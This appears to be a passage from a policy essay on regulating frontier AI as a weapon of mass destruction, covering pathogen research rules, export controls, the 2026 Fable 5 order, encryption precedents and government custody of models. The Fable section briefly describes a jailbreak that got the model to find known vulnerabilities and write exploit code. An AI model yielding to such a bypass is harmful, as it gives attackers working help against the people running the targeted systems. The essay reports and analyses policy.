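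Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. As in the *Progressive* case, the higher court left the main question undecided, so Dutch scientists still did not know whether the government could lawfully require a licence for a manuscript.

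Both governments allowed full publication after months of delay. They would have had more options before the experiments began, when funders could still have refused the money or set conditions. US policy on dangerous pathogens has since focused on that earlier stage.

### Pathogen research policy up to 2026

The United States introduced reviews of risky federally funded research in 2012 and revised them several times. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and to write a stricter policy. Agencies halted 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

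*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with any biological agent if the research is intended to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, a single independent body must review it, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. Scientists must assess their own proposals in writing before they apply. If they fail to recognise and report banned research, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The select agent rules also remain in force.

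Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy depends on the possible consequences of the research. This approach can cover a danger that nobody has listed, but it leaves scientists less certain about what is allowed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to deter all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lawmakers would face the same choice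 with AI, between a list of models that soon goes out of date and a description of harm that developers must interpret themselves.

The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions until January 2027 to set up review committees. It works mainly through grants and contracts. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though refusal may count against them if they later apply for money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. Funding conditions would constrain frontier AI even less, because private investors and customers pay for most of it.

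The policy barely covers AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Purely computational research is still permitted, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. An American company may therefore train a model that designs pathogens, but a federally funded laboratory that wants to make one of those pathogens must first determine whether the ban applies.

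## Export controls on AI models and on access to them

Export law applies to anyone in the United States who sends controlled goods, software or know-how to a foreigner, regardless of who funded the work, unlike conditions on federal grants. In June 2026 the US government used export law to force a frontier model off the market, the first time it had used a WMD control to do so.

### How US export law works

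The State Department controls military items through its Munitions List, which includes nuclear weapons and chemical and biological agents adapted for war. Nearly every export of a listed item needs a licence, and the department's policy is to refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. Its list gives each item a control number, which determines which destinations require a licence. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology, and the remaining digits identify the entry. Most ordinary products have no entry of their own and can go almost anywhere without a licence.

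A government that regarded frontier models as WMD would logically put them on the Munitions List. The State Department also licenses "defense services", which include helping a foreigner use a listed item. A company that answered foreigners' requests with a listed model would arguably be providing such a service, even if the model never left its servers. The Commerce Department has no equally broad power over ordinary dual-use items, and this gap caused much of the legal trouble in June 2026.

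The Commerce Department has catch-all rules for WMD. An exporter generally needs a licence for any item, even an ordinary laptop, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to develop or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another rule forbids Americans to support such work abroad in any way, including by providing services. An AI company that knowingly helped a foreign weapons laboratory would therefore break the law whether or not a chatbot's reply is an export. But these rules, like the federal provision on teaching someone to make a WMD, apply only if the company knows of the plan.

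Exports can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer from India with a temporary work visa opens controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees.

Two exemptions protect open science. Commerce does not control technology or software that its owner has published, for instance by posting it online for anyone to download and pass on. It also does not control knowledge that arises in fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication. A university team can therefore usually share a new training method with foreign students before the paper appears. A company that keeps the same method secret qualifies for neither exemption, though it needs a licence only if some control applies.

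The Commerce Department can narrow the export-control exemption for published material. It has already excluded some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns from the exemption, so it could try to exclude model weights too. Such a rule would raise First Amendment questions, but Congress would not need to pass a new statute if the courts accepted that weights are software or technology.

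Finally, BIS can send a company an is-informed letter telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. BIS used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, writes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) that the letters usually concern exports to particular buyers who may be involved in WMD-related activities. He considers the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

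### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's protections, and the government learned of their report.

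At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

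*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who gave the clearest account of the government's reasons. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and he described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and used export law only after the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official likewise blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

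Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company thought that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this one, nobody could release a new frontier model. A cybersecurity executive who had seen the research told Ma (2026) that it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

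Later tests mostly supported Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's statement of 12 June had not mentioned. But every model Anthropic tested, including its own small and much cheaper Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, the government has published no evidence that Fable gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, and a ban of this kind should have depended on whether it did.

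The choice of Anthropic as the target also raised suspicion that officials acted out of hostility. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts do not prove hostility, but the suspicion is hard to disprove because the letter stated no standard.

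Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although Mythos had fewer safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This order makes sense because export controls work best when the seller knows its customers. Anthropic could give the government a list of the organisations using Mythos, but not of everyone who might use Fable.

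Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It did so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. The company also made four commitments:

- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
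- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this was a continuation of existing cooperation, and none of it required Anthropic to check its users' nationality. The government ended a ban on foreign users by accepting better safeguards for all users. That suggests that officials cared more about what Fable could do than about who was using it, and that they used export law because it was the fastest tool they had.

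### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited two legal provisions. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section expressly lets Commerce impose these controls by telling a company that it needs a licence. But the section covers technologies identified through a process with public notice and comment, and there is no public sign that agencies had identified either model this way.

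The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter went much further, covering foreigners of every nationality, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

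Even if both provisions applied, Commerce would still have to show that access to a model is an export. Fable's users exchange text with Anthropic's servers and never receive the weights. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the view that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted that they were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived. The House had also passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

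The rule on deemed exports does not help Commerce much. It applies when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology, but a customer does not. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for the company's foreign researchers, who were also among the people most able to fix the jailbreak.

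Commerce could argue that customers can extract the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer much of the original's ability, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering of ordinary software. Customers receive object code, the form that a computer runs, and a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from it. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every chat a release of the model.

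Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that a model's reply may itself be controlled technology if it gives a foreigner information necessary to develop a controlled item. An employee who emailed the same information could certainly be making an export, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the law by having software write the email. But this theory supports controlling dangerous replies, not a whole model that also gives harmless ones. To defend the letter with this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the two.

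On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, briefly giving a court the chance to rule on the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. This was a sensible choice because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Legion also invoked a law that protects the flow of "informational materials", such as books and films, from economic sanctions.

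Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in July, after Anthropic restored access, so the case produced no ruling. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Under the published law, Commerce would probably have lost on customers' access and won on foreign employees who handle the weights. But the order achieved its purpose in 18 days, much faster than a court normally decides such a question, so a weak legal basis may not discourage another such order.

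### From model weights to chips

The Commerce Department once had a much clearer control on models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, created control number 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations whose weights had not been published. It excluded those less powerful than the best open-weight model, because restricting their export would protect nothing if anyone could download a stronger model for free.

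Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the administration objected that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. These complaints were mainly about the rule's worldwide licensing system for chips, which had angered allies. The control on weights was dropped with the rest of the rule, although officials had offered little argument against it specifically.

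The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS sent a formal repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, his department was refusing to enforce the only control number ever created for model weights. This may be why he had to rely on interim powers and a rule about military intelligence.

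The Bureau of Industry and Security removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced a new control on chips. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

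Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

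"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a large cluster among neighbouring buildings.

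At 40 per cent of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s carry out about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old control on weights. A Chinese company that stays below the limit therefore has no practical chance of training a model of that size there, but it can still run a finished one, because even a very large model needs only a few dozen chips to run.

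Controlling chips has several advantages over controlling weights. Governments can track shipments of chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but a licence requirement does not stop a thief from copying weights. A ban on exporting American weights also does nothing to stop Chinese companies from training their own models, which the new rule is meant to hinder. Finally, chip controls are not open to the objection that they restrict speech.

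The new rule also avoids the legal weakness of the Anthropic letter. BIS controlled the shipment of the chip according to how the data centre would later use it, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Five months after the letter, Commerce had a detailed policy on remote access to chips but still had not published a rule on remote access to models.

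The table shows roughly how the law applied in December 2026.

| Activity | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A foreign employee opens a model's weights in California | Usually not, since weights no longer have their own control number |
| A foreign customer uses a model on a US server | Not according to the old advisory opinions, though the June letter assumed otherwise |
| A company posts a model's weights online for anyone to download | No, because the weights are then published |
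| An exporter ships advanced chips to a Malaysian company | Yes |
| An exporter ships advanced chips to a data centre that it knows serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes, wherever the data centre is |

In the first two cases, Commerce could still demand a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a technical threshold for dangerous models, using the export regulations' holding category for newly sensitive items. Developers would then know in advance whether a model needed a licence.

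### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to treat widely useful software as a weapon. Until 1996, strong encryption was on the Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks. American companies could generally export only weakened versions, so Netscape offered its browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a couple of parallel computers.

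The controls failed largely because programmers in other countries could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and a single copy on the internet could supply everyone. The controls also relied on distinctions that became hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption source code but not a disk with the same code. Many websites still supported the weakened export-grade ciphers long after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force those sites to fall back on them, even when the visitor was American.

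In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and a federal judge agreed. The government meanwhile moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list but kept the licence requirement, so Bernstein extended his challenge to the new rules.

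In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for him by two to one. The judges treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint and found that it lacked the necessary safeguards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline for a final decision and were not subject to judicial review. The ruling covered only source code and left open whether the same protection extends to object code, which people rarely read.

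The full appeals court withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling, which lawyers often cite as having ended the encryption controls, so that it could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Clinton administration let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. American companies were losing foreign sales, and this commercial pressure had at least as much to do with the change as the courts did.

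In one respect, AI is easier to control than encryption was, because training an advanced model takes scarce chips that a government can withhold. A programmer in the 1990s could write a strong cipher on a home computer. The comparison with encryption holds much better for models that have already been released.

### Whether model weights are speech

*Bernstein* would be a useful precedent for anyone who wanted to publish weights without a licence, but weights are not much like Snuffle's source code. A trained programmer can learn from reading source code, but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers, and even specialists need elaborate tools to work out what a small part of a model does. For this reason, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark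 and Scher also think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Another article in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, being made from human writing and used to produce more of it. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction was the narrowest way to serve a compelling purpose. The argument is stronger for a model's replies than for its weights, since the design of a tool for producing speech, such as the blueprint of a printing press, is not itself the speech that the tool produces.

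Courts may treat model weights as speech but still allow some restrictions on them. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for copying encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but let the government restrict what it did when someone ran it, as long as the restriction did not burden much more speech than necessary. Under the same approach, courts would probably allow a licence requirement for weights that give expert help with pathogens. They would be less likely to uphold a rule that covered every large model regardless of what it could do.

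Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court if it wants to block the film, and must prove its case there. Applied to AI, these rules would place little burden on the government when it had good evidence. They would have changed the events of June 2026 considerably, because Commerce would have had to show a judge the Amazon report within days.

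### Once the weights are public

Export law can do little to control published weights, because it exempts published material and nobody can recall the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The most obvious point at which to control an open model is the decision to publish it. A licence requirement could stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model, but it would not bind developers in other countries. Controls on chips can help both before and after release, by making it harder to train the next open model and by limiting how many copies of a large model an attacker can run at once. They can do much less about small models, which run on an ordinary workstation.

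Companies that host models are another possible target. By late summer 2026, US officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models, partly because they accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could stop American cloud companies from offering a Chinese model, which would inconvenience their customers. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies, and the sanctions would barely affect an attacker abroad.

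Some critics would abandon much of this. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs, and to keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. That duty would have to apply before release, when a developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data or decide to keep the weights private.

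The Fable case shows that the effect of restricting access to a model depends heavily on what is already public. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models. For 18 days, a hospital in Ohio could not use Fable to look for such flaws in its own systems, although anyone with enough chips could use Kimi to look for them.

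## Government ownership and military custody

Export controls leave a model with the company that built it. No nuclear state lets a private company own a warhead, so a government that took the WMD label literally would have to decide who should hold a frontier model's weights. It could nationalise the developers or choose one of the milder options the United States has tried with reactors, aircraft and bombs.

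### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who decides on use | Who answers for harm | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership under licence | The company | The company, within the terms of its licence | The company | Nuclear power stations |
| Private operation under government security rules | The company, at approved sites with cleared staff | The company, though the government can forbid customers or uses | The company, sometimes with government backing | Makers of military aircraft |
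| Government ownership with contractors | The government, at a site that a contractor runs | A government agency | Mostly the government, which usually covers the contractor's losses | Los Alamos laboratory |
| Military possession | The armed forces | Commanders, under the president | The government, but victims can rarely sue | Deployed nuclear weapons |

The public bears some of the risk even when the government only licenses private companies, and it bears more as the government's role grows. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies and promised public money beyond their insurance, because firms would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Victims are worst off when the military holds the technology. A hospital could sue a company whose AI agent had damaged its systems, but if a military AI agent did the same damage in wartime, the hospital would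 probably get nothing, because the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat.

Unlike a warhead, a model can be copied, so the armed forces can hold one copy of the weights while the company sells access to another. Taking a copy therefore need not hurt the company's business, but it also does nothing to prevent misuse of the company's copy.

### Civilian and military control of the bomb

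The United States argued over custody of the atomic bomb within weeks of the end of the Second World War. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have set up a part-time commission with a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to fill the top posts, and punished breaches of secrecy with long prison terms. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and President Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon proposed a full-time commission of civilians instead.

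McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada led Congress to add strict secrecy rules and a committee to represent the armed forces. The act gave the new civilian commission ownership of all fissile material and outlawed private ownership. The commission also kept the finished weapons unless the president ordered it to hand them over.

The armed forces asked for the weapons in 1948. Truman refused because, according to the diary of his defense secretary, he did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the Air Force nine bombs. President Eisenhower transferred many more so that they would be ready if the country were attacked by surprise, and by 1967 the armed forces held practically all of them. Civilian custody lasted only as long as the country had time to wait for a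 handover. A civilian agency holding AI models for cyber defence would come under the same pressure much sooner, since an attack on a network can take minutes.

In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel from the government until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. A similar arrangement for AI would let companies run their services on large state-owned computing clusters. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 because these tasks conflicted. An agency that owned frontier models while licensing private competitors would have an even clearer conflict of interest.

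### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department and Anthropic fought publicly in February 2026 over control of a frontier model's use. The department had been running Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, and wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February and gave it three days to agree.

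Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

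Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, the official who had written the case for the designation emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

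Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the procurement law. The department's whole case was a four-page memorandum, in which it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the government could not rebut evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to choose other suppliers.

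The government won the other case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to evidence in the California case, an installed model does not change, so Anthropic could manipulate Claude in this way only by supplying a new version, and the department tests each version before using it.

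In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts but may not forbid its contractors from using Claude in their civilian business.

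Part of the Defense Department had wanted more of Anthropic's technology throughout. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using an early version of Mythos despite the designation. By June, about six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026).

Some NSA staff then lost access to the model because of the government's own actions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the cuts affected teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses. They had permission to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defence, and the June export order disrupted it. An agency with its own copy of the weights would not have depended on a company's partner programme, which is a practical argument for some form of government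 custody.

### Legal ways to take control

The Defense Production Act gives the president two main powers over companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that officials regularly use one of them, the power to put government orders ahead of other customers'. The act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials and services on conditions he chooses. Administrations have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, except for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have hardly tested its limits.

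The government's legal case depends largely on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. If it demanded Claude without the two contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the company might have a First Amendment right to decide how its model responds.

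By the same reasoning, an order for one more copy to install on military computers would be fairly easy to defend, since Anthropic already supplies the department that way, but an order for its training code would be harder to defend. When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any use after that depends on a renewal.

Neither power makes the government the owner of a company. The original act of 1950 also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In April 1952, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. His lawyers called the act's requisition procedure too slow and relied on the president's general powers instead. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could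 not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

*Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle to a presidential order seizing an AI company, but it protects a company's government contracts much less. Anthropic cited the case in challenging Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude. Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims but rejected this one, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional power to tell agencies what to stop buying.

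Congress could authorise a seizure through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation but hardly limits the kind of property the government may take. A new statute would be the safest legal basis for any of the arrangements, and it could specify who may use the models and who must pay for harm. Rozenshtein argues that the Pentagon dispute arose because Congress had never set rules for military AI.

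### What a seizure would take and cost

If Congress authorised the government to seize Anthropic's best model, the cheapest option would be to copy the weights and the software needed to run them. The government would also need chips and engineers, but commercial users would notice no change.

Courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. If the government used its copy only for its own work, Anthropic would lose roughly the fees it could have charged. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to 200 million dollars over two years, so even a price ten times higher would be small compared with defence spending.

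Taking the model exclusively would cost more, because Anthropic would lose all its sales of the model until a newer one replaced it. If the model earned a profit of 2 billion dollars a month and had six months left on the market, the loss would be about 12 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why even an exclusive seizure would cost far less than the company is worth. The seizure would not solve the government's problem for long, because the researchers could train an equally good model. The government would also have to ban them from doing so or take over the company.

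In November 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a stock market value of $1.4 trillion, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

Buying the ordinary shares at that price would still not give the government control. The founders' company holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust holds another that lets it appoint most of the board. Neither share carries a claim to the company's profits. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize these two shares alone, and that a court might set the compensation far below the value of the whole company. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim, because Anthropic had warned them that the trust could act against their financial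 interests.

The plan is legally untested. Porcaro notes that minority shareholders have a better case for compensation if the government shuts a company down than if it runs the business much as before. A government that treated AI as a WMD and took control to end public access would therefore strengthen their case, and might end up paying for most of the company anyway.

The WMD label would not exempt the government from paying for the models it seized. The 1946 act required just compensation for owners of the fissile material it nationalised. Congress could try to avoid paying by first banning private possession of frontier models. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused compensation to owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, after the government banned them. But the judges reasoned that an older ban on machine guns had limited the owners' rights from the start, and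 no such ban existed when Anthropic trained its models.

Commercial users would probably have to bear their own losses. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, and a customer, Omnia, lost a contract to buy steel below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A firm that had built its software on a seized model would be in much the same position. It could move to a competitor's model, as many did in June, but it would have to retest its product and accept whatever the new model did worse.

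### Proposals for a national project

Most proposals for government control stop short of seizure. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, as Gibbons recalls. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for AI companies, with top priority for their supplies. This programme would have left the models in private hands, unlike the wartime project's laboratories and factories, which the government owned.

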